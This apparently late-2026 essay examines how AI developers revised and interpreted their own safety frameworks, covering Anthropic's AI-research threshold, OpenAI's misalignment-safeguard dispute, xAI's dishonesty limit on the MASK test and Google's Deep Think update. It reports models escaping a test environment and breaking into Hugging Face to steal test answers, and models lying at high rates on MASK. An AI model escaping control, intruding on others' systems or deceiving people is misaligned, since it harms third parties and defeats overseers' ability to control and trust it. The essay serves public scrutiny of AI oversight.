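| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the growth of AI's effective scale |
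| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same doubling, defined as faster progress in AI capabilities, as opposed to more productive researchers |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation and likely to accelerate further |

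The February change removed the lower level, the automation of entry-level research. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. If a model had crossed the lower level, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. That duty partly survives, as the company now covers this risk in its regular reports. Although the change removed an earlier threshold, version 3.0 also says that earlier thresholds, or ones that are easier to measure, might be sensible.

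The company described the April change as a clarification, but the two readings it separated differ greatly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains an example in which AI's effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, because developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which multiplies effective scale by 81 (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

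In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so tripling algorithmic progress without more computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the figure at four to nine times. In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth. Anthropic therefore chose the much more demanding reading. It was also the more natural one, though, because the February wording referred to AI progress and did not mention researchers.

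In July, Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI systems doing research made up the loss. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not count towards the threshold, because the trend might continue at the same pace. That is sensible if the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company could owe half its progress to AI without crossing it. Another part of the current wording makes the threshold easier to reach by letting Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December 2026.

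### A separate document for California

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic endorsed the law but did not use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Gallagher, this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. This leaves the detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and the company's legal duties vague. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the framework, because it is easy to satisfy.

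Anthropic explains that laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, and that it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most important measures. OpenAI also wrote a separate document for the new laws. A company that could be fined for every lapse has an obvious reason to promise less, so Anthropic might publish a weaker policy if the whole policy had to be legally binding. The objection is still sound, because the law cannot hold Anthropic to promises that are only in the main policy. But using the main policy to comply would not have preserved the pause. Gallagher notes that nothing in the current laws prevents a company from weakening its framework, so Anthropic would have had to obey the old rule only until it rewrote it.

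### Promises that depend on competitors

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company to the mast. Another argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes. He had also proposed "escape clauses" in earlier writing, which would release a company from its promises if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. His critic answered that the policy could have stated such a condition openly.

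OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause on rivals that release equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Under that clause, OpenAI's own safeguards apply unless the company can justify an exception.

Anthropic has reversed the burden of proof. An appendix lists the only two situations in which it must delay a model beyond the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must first make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must first match their safety. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

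Neither duty to delay applies if Anthropic has even one close rival whose safety is poor or unknown. Anthropic gave this same situation as its reason for dropping the pause, so the appendix is consistent with its argument, but the appendix sets no firm rule for the most dangerous kind of race. Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

OpenAI's clause is weak in a different way, because it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival's release and judge for itself whether overall risk has risen. But OpenAI must announce that it is using the exception, so outsiders know when it does. Anthropic can decide, without visibly changing its policy, that the evidence about its competitors is too uncertain to require a delay.

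### Learning or self-interest

Several of Anthropic's revisions came shortly before the old wording might have mattered. The company excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard. It dropped the lower AI research level two weeks after admitting that this level was hard to rule out. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company had plausibly crossed the new threshold by 15 July, a week after the July revision.

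A self-interested company would change its rules at such moments, but so would an honest one, because people tend to discover a rule's flaws when they try to apply it. The direction of the changes does not settle whether Anthropic acted out of self-interest either, because it has also added thresholds, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

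On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Now it must be able to replace scarce experts, which is harder, but the weapons need only be as bad as COVID-19. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the new threshold. The model might have crossed the old one, given the help it could offer well-resourced attackers. But crossing it would only have required Anthropic to extend existing protections to more kinds of use, so the company had little to gain from the change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing experts is the main scenario but worries that Anthropic no longer looks at others.

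Dropping the pause could save Anthropic far more, and Karnofsky's account is direct evidence of a conflict of interest in that decision. It does not show that the company's stated reasons were insincere, since people can learn something true about a rule and also be glad of an excuse to remove it.

Anthropic could make them easier to tell apart by publishing, with each revision, how its latest models would have fared under the old wording. It already publishes comparisons of the texts, but not of the conclusions each version would lead to. An outside assessor could check when staff proposed a change and which test results they had already seen. Readers would need to see enough of the assessor's evidence, and they might not. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

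Anthropic could also follow an inconvenient rule before changing it. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he wants them to accept real disadvantages from following a rule first, even when they think it is mistaken. Anthropic did something like this with ASL-3, but it withdrew the promise to pause before any model had tested it.

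## Three releases in which developers interpreted their own rules

A developer can also leave a rule in place and decide for itself what the rule requires. Between August 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models) each released a model that critics thought broke the developer's own safety framework. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what a rule meant. xAI's case concerned which models a rule covered, and Google's concerned when a model had changed enough to need new tests.

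The Midas Project tracks all three cases on Watchtower, its public dashboard of policy changes and apparent violations. It compares published frameworks with system cards and asks companies to explain discrepancies. It is a campaign group, so it is not neutral, and it must rely on what the companies publish or tell it.

### What OpenAI's cybersecurity rule meant

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence the model was this capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main cyber tests. In one test, which involved attacking simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for its predecessor.

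OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that a High cyber rating requires, among other things, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", which means wide use of the model inside OpenAI. Unlike safeguards against misuse, which protect against malicious users, these protect against the model itself, for instance if it deceives its developers or sabotages their research. This requirement mattered in practice because OpenAI's engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

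OpenAI did not claim to have met this standard. It had monitored internal use of its Codex models for five months, but not in real time, and conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal risks. It argued instead that the duty did not apply. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

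The phrase in OpenAI's note does come from the framework, which sets out its rules in a table with one column for dangers and another for safeguards. For High cyber capability, the first column describes two dangers. Attackers could automate existing kinds of cyberattack, and a model could get around OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment but does not repeat that condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, since a safeguard against the second danger has little use if the danger cannot arise.

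A separate entry on long-range autonomy is no clearer. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category, but doesn't specify whether the model must also be autonomous. If autonomy did not matter, OpenAI would have been required to produce such a report since July 2025, when it first treated a model as High in biology. That requirement would be surprisingly broad, which gives some support to OpenAI's claim of ambiguity.

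Another passage supports the critics. OpenAI lists the arguments it may use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". Listing that argument would make little sense if the rule already exempted models without autonomy. OpenAI could therefore have tried to satisfy the rule by making a documented case that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long, including an assessment of the remaining risk.

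The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework within days of the release, and therefore of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the complaint and OpenAI's reply that it was confident of its compliance. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, gave the same reading before the dispute began, describing cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

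Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI would have been in breach even under its own interpretation of the rules. The company treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed evidence that the model was not autonomous, but it admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

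The results in the system card are mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and an American government testing centre observed the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the harder, multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular gave it. OpenAI may have been right that the model lacked the autonomy to be dangerous, and its spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. Still, the company applied a precautionary standard to only one half of its condition, and it could not measure the other half well.

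OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases about which models the framework covers. The California attorney general could also bring a case under SB 53 and ask a court to decide. In February the attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

Five months later, the danger the rule was meant to address became real. During a cyber test in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a closed environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. They reportedly operated on their own for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI could no longer point to a lack of autonomy. The incident suggests that little time passed between the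 release OpenAI considered exempt and models that were clearly not exempt. It does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, since the July models were newer.

The escape also led to a new argument about the wording of OpenAI's Critical level. Johnston and Calvin thought the models had reached it. But the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and promised a technical report.

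In February OpenAI had promised to make its meaning explicit in a future version of the framework. It was still preparing that version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September the Midas Project made a second complaint, claiming that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). OpenAI defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

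By then California had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The department presents this as a case about cybersecurity incidents, so a judge may never have to decide what the misalignment rule required of GPT-5.3-Codex.

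### Which models xAI's honesty limit covered

xAI published its first complete safety framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had set itself. According to Gallagher, it included a clear limit: xAI may not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Few rules in safety frameworks are so easy to check, because a reader only has to compare two numbers.

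MASK separates lying from ignorance. The testers first ask a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then put it in a situation where it has a reason to say something else. For instance, a model might correctly state that a company has recalled a product, then deny the recall when told to answer as the company's spokesperson. xAI counts an answer as dishonest only if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Dodging the question or having no consistent belief does not count as dishonesty, so the rates of honesty and dishonesty do not have to add up to 100%.

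About a week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 on MASK, far over the limit.

xAI wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns", because it had built the model for coding and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. It thought that its safety training might explain part of the high rate, since it had taught the model to answer any request without a clear harmful intent. It also judged the risk of losing control of the model to be low, because the model scored below Grok 4 on every test of dangerous knowledge and hacking skill.

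This argument has some merit. xAI ran MASK on the model as a chatbot, without the software that lets it edit files and run programs. A model that lies when it plays a spokesperson may still report accurately whether its code works, and MASK provides little evidence about that. But earlier in the same card, xAI justified running its usual safety tests on the grounds that people could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model, a use it then treated as too rare for the MASK result to matter.

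Gallagher and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the framework, also argue that a dishonest coding agent could do more harm than a dishonest chatbot, not less, because it acts on computers with less supervision. The critique adds that xAI never directly acknowledged exceeding its limit. If chat questions are the wrong test for a coding agent, xAI needed a better test of the agent's honesty. It had no replacement, so in effect it exempted the model from the rule.

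A later release, Grok 4 Fast (September 2025), raised the same problem within a single product. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model that can either reason before it answers or skip the reasoning to save time. Microsoft, which offers the model to its customers, lists both results in *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*.

| Model | Dishonest answers on MASK | Under the 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|
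| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Yes |

If the limit applies to each mode of a model, xAI should not have offered Grok 4 Fast without reasoning. If it applies only to the mode that scores best, a company can pass by testing the model with reasoning and still sell it without reasoning as well.

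Gallagher reports an "honesty rate" of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, just below the threshold. She almost certainly meant that 49% of the answers were dishonest, because the limit is on dishonesty and xAI reports MASK results as dishonesty rates. If only 49% had been honest, as many as 51% could have been dishonest, and the model might have exceeded the limit.

On either reading, the result is very close to the limit. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance can shift a score near 50% by about three points in either direction. A rate of 49% passes under the rule, but it is weak evidence that the model is more honest than one that scored 51%. The developer can also lower the rate by instructing the model to be honest. xAI still reports MASK results. It corrected the one for Grok 4.6 five days after first publishing it, according to the change log in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

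An outsider who pays for access to a Grok model can check xAI's numbers by running MASK, since most of the questions are public. But when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, SB 53 had not yet taken effect and the framework was a voluntary promise, so only xAI could decide what the results required and enforce it.

### When Google's update needed new tests

On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses much more computing power on each answer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* also reported a smaller gain, from 37.5% to 48.4%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions.

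Google published no safety results with the update. It had committed in its framework to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Calvin asked on social media whether he had missed the system card, and said it would be "nuts" to release such a large improvement without one.

The Midas Project put the question to Google. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that the new Deep Think was a way of running that model, and describes how Google corrected its first statement.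 Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, similarly describes the Deep Think upgrade as the technical foundation of the new model.

The first defence failed on the facts, since Google had tested one model and given paying users access to another. After the correction, Google still maintained that its framework did not strictly require new tests, because the added capability was not of the kind that triggers them. This defence is harder to dismiss, because a model can improve greatly at solving abstract puzzles while barely improving at helping someone make a weapon. But a developer cannot know whether that is true of a particular model until it has tested that model. A duty to test would have little use if it began only after Google had established that an increase in capability was dangerous.

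While people still believed that Deep Think ran on the old model, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google on different grounds. He argued that a model's ability depends on how much computing power a user spends on each answer, and that anyone could already build a system around Gemini 3 Pro that used more than Deep Think did. He thought companies should measure what a model can do when a tester spends, say, $1,000 on a problem. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, the release of Deep Think would have changed little.

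The review of Gemini 3.1 Pro responds that a test was needed either way. If Deep Think was no better than what users could build themselves, Google should already have tested Gemini 3 Pro with an equally powerful setup. If it was better, it needed its own tests. Even an equivalent product matters, because people who could not have built such a system can now buy access to it.

Google's earlier practice also suggests that it regarded Deep Think as something to test separately. It had published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for the previous version. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it said that Gemini 3 Deep Think was still in safety testing, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* noted.

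The results Google eventually published were reassuring. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached no alert thresholds beyond those Gemini 3 Pro had already reached, and Google found Deep Think no more dangerous than the ordinary version of the new model once it took the extra cost into account. Google also says that it tested before launch, so it may have done what its rule required while denying that the rule applied. For a week, outsiders had no way to know this or even to tell which model they were using. Only Google could have settled the matter then, although the attorney general could later have demanded its records.

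Google published a new version of its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, finds that the new version is clearer about how and when Google reassesses updated models. The commentary also notes that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, has not written a separate framework to comply with the new laws. Regulators can therefore probably hold Google to its promise to test updated models.

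### Whose interpretation should count

All three companies favoured an interpretation that let their release stand. These cases do not show how often developers are lenient with themselves, because critics have no reason to complain when a company reads its rules strictly. OpenAI read its rules strictly in the same system card when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that it qualified.

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer. If the same principle applied to safety frameworks, OpenAI would have had to provide the misalignment safeguards first and change the wording afterwards. The Midas Project made the milder request that OpenAI clarify the rule before releasing the model. This would still have been an improvement, since a company that interprets a rule after finishing a model already knows which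 interpretation would let it release the model.

Strict enforcement, however, can put more open developers at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz, who believes that OpenAI broke its framework, concedes that critics are punishing the company for having made good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. Calvin similarly worried, in Google's case, that companies that disclose nothing get "a free pass" while those that disclose risks attract scrutiny. Critics could identify xAI's breach within days because the company had specified a test and a numerical limit. It could have avoided the embarrassment by promising only to keep dishonesty at an acceptable level.

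## Anthropic's judgement on AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is much harder to apply than a numerical limit, such as a dishonesty rate of 50%, because no test directly measures how fast a company is progressing or how much of that progress is due to AI. In 2026 the company twice judged the danger to be low, in February for Claude Opus 4.6 and in August for the models it had by mid-July. METR reviewed both judgements with access to unpublished material. It agreed each time that the danger was low, but found the February evidence inadequate and thought that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

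### Why faster AI research can be dangerous

Most thresholds in safety frameworks concern what a customer or a thief might do with a model. A model that speeds up AI research can create danger before it has any customers, because the developer itself uses it. If it helps researchers build a better model sooner, that model can help them build the next one sooner still. Training the model to refuse this work isn't a solution, because the developer wants the model to do it.

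Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. Suppose a developer expects to reach the next level of biological risk in a year and needs the whole year to build safeguards. If the pace of progress doubles, the dangerous model arrives after six months, when the safeguards are half finished. People may also lose track of what is happening inside the company. In the share-sale filing that Zinner examined, Anthropic warned investors that parts of its work may become too difficult for any group of humans to understand and control.

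How bad this could get depends on whether faster research leads to even faster research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, explains that researchers use up the easy ideas first, so they need more and more help from AI to sustain a faster rate of progress, but better models also give more help. If the extra help outweighs the growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

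### Why task-based tests stopped helping

A developer can test for this capability by giving a model research tasks and counting how many it completes. Anthropic did this for years, but by February 2026 its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work.

METR had a similar problem with its own tests. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The Decoder reported that the result for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what METR could measure. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. One more success on those five raises the score on them by 20 percentage points, so luck on one task can change the result. METR could add longer tasks, but somebody has to write each one and work out how long a person would need for it.

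Even a test with no maximum score can reveal little about the pace of research. In one recurring test, Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The result grew seventeenfold in a year, but nobody thinks Anthropic's research sped up by nearly that much. Faster code helps with one step, and researchers still have to choose good experiments and wait for them to finish. The amount of code produced has the same weakness as a measure. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

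Outside assessors have therefore come to depend more on what the developer tells them. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had ten working days to try the model, and gave it a few tasks, such as a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. In late November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

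### The survey of 16 employees

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was therefore very low. Most of its tests were saturated, so it based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the questions, which Anthropic had shared privately. The most important one was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

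If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, each would have chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. The result would have been the same if all 16 had put the chance at 1%. But a 40% chance is far from "very low". If a company cleared five models, each with an independent 40% chance of being over the threshold, it would have a 92% chance of being wrong at least once (1 − 0.6⁵). METR recommended adding an answer such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

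Five of the 16 employees initially chose an answer above the lowest, and Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. These explanations are plausible because the question was complicated. But Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with the 11 people who had chosen the lowest answer, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question. Its follow-up could therefore correct only mistakes that overstated the danger.

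METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It classed this as a minor problem. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in its report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and rated this a significant issue. The other 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up. Anthropic was expected to correct the report.

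The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Its title referred to ASL-4, the safety level Anthropic would have to apply if the model crossed the threshold, and Anthropic told staff in the opening that their answers were a main input to that decision. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to Anthropic explaining the survey's purpose, but it thought the title and opening made reassuring answers somewhat more likely, and that the table might lead people to understate what the model could do.

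More broadly, METR's earlier randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how much AI helps them. It was especially sceptical of people who had spent little time with a model guessing the most it could do with better tools.

A staff survey was still sensible. These employees knew what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does, which no set of test questions captures, and they could try the model on their own work. Anthropic also had examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, among other evidence. METR found that this evidence, which Anthropic shared privately, meaningfully lowered the apparent risk. But Anthropic was wrong to treat 16 people's answers to a coarse question as its main reason for ruling out the capability.

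### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it found that the published evidence was not enough to establish this, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone.

The argument was also missing two steps. Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully replace researchers, but AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing them. METR gave the example of AI that writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses the results while people only choose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous research in other fields. METR thought this was probably true, but wanted an argument for it.

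METR was persuaded by its own tests of the model, and by the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, more than two months before METR finished its review on 27 April. Evidence from public use comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. The verdict on Opus 4.6 was correct, but this is weak evidence that the same method would work for a more capable model, since the survey could have produced the same unanimous result for a model with a 40% chance of being over the threshold.

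Anthropic deserves credit for letting this criticism appear. The terms of the review allowed it to veto publication, but it did not do so and redacted nothing. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never been published.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covered February to July. By then the company had replaced the question about entry-level researchers with one about pace, mainly whether AI had doubled the speed of progress. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority"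 of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems.

In its public report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

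METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. A leading indicator is an early sign of progress that changes before finished models score better on benchmarks. The figure is 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research anywhere near that precisely. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

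Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for the choice of words. "Roughly two" reveals no more about Anthropic's methods than "less than two" does. Anthropic could have redacted the 1.97 figure from METR's review in November but did not, so three months later, at least, it did not consider the number too sensitive to publish.

The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only once a model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review anyway, but Mowshowitz noted in August that it had not. Anthropic did invite METR in, and METR's staff started work two days before the report came out, so the company was not trying to avoid all scrutiny.

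METR published its review of the August report on 5 November. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is high. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed it. METR's complaint was that the public version understated how close the decision had been, not that the decision was plainly wrong.

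### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The review was part of a larger investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

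Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers that can be graded. METR added that it would not be surprised if the improvement were actually closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's main estimate is that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

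| How METR estimated the pace | Compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on choices such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone are therefore consistent with Anthropic progressing only slightly faster than before or nearly three times as fast.

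METR also warned that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger. In the example above, if a fairer figure for the earlier rate were 12.5 points a year instead of ten, the same 19 points would be an acceleration by a factor of only about 1.5. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which may partly explain why the estimate was lower with all developers' models. Its other explanation was that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

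Some of the evidence came from unreleased models, so an outsider who waits for each public launch can miss an acceleration while it is happening. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is much harder to sustain when unreleased models are included, because scores kept rising quickly. METR dated these models by when most employees could first use them.

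### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Anthropic's threshold requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, but Anthropic could have been progressing faster for reasons unrelated to AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase.

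Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

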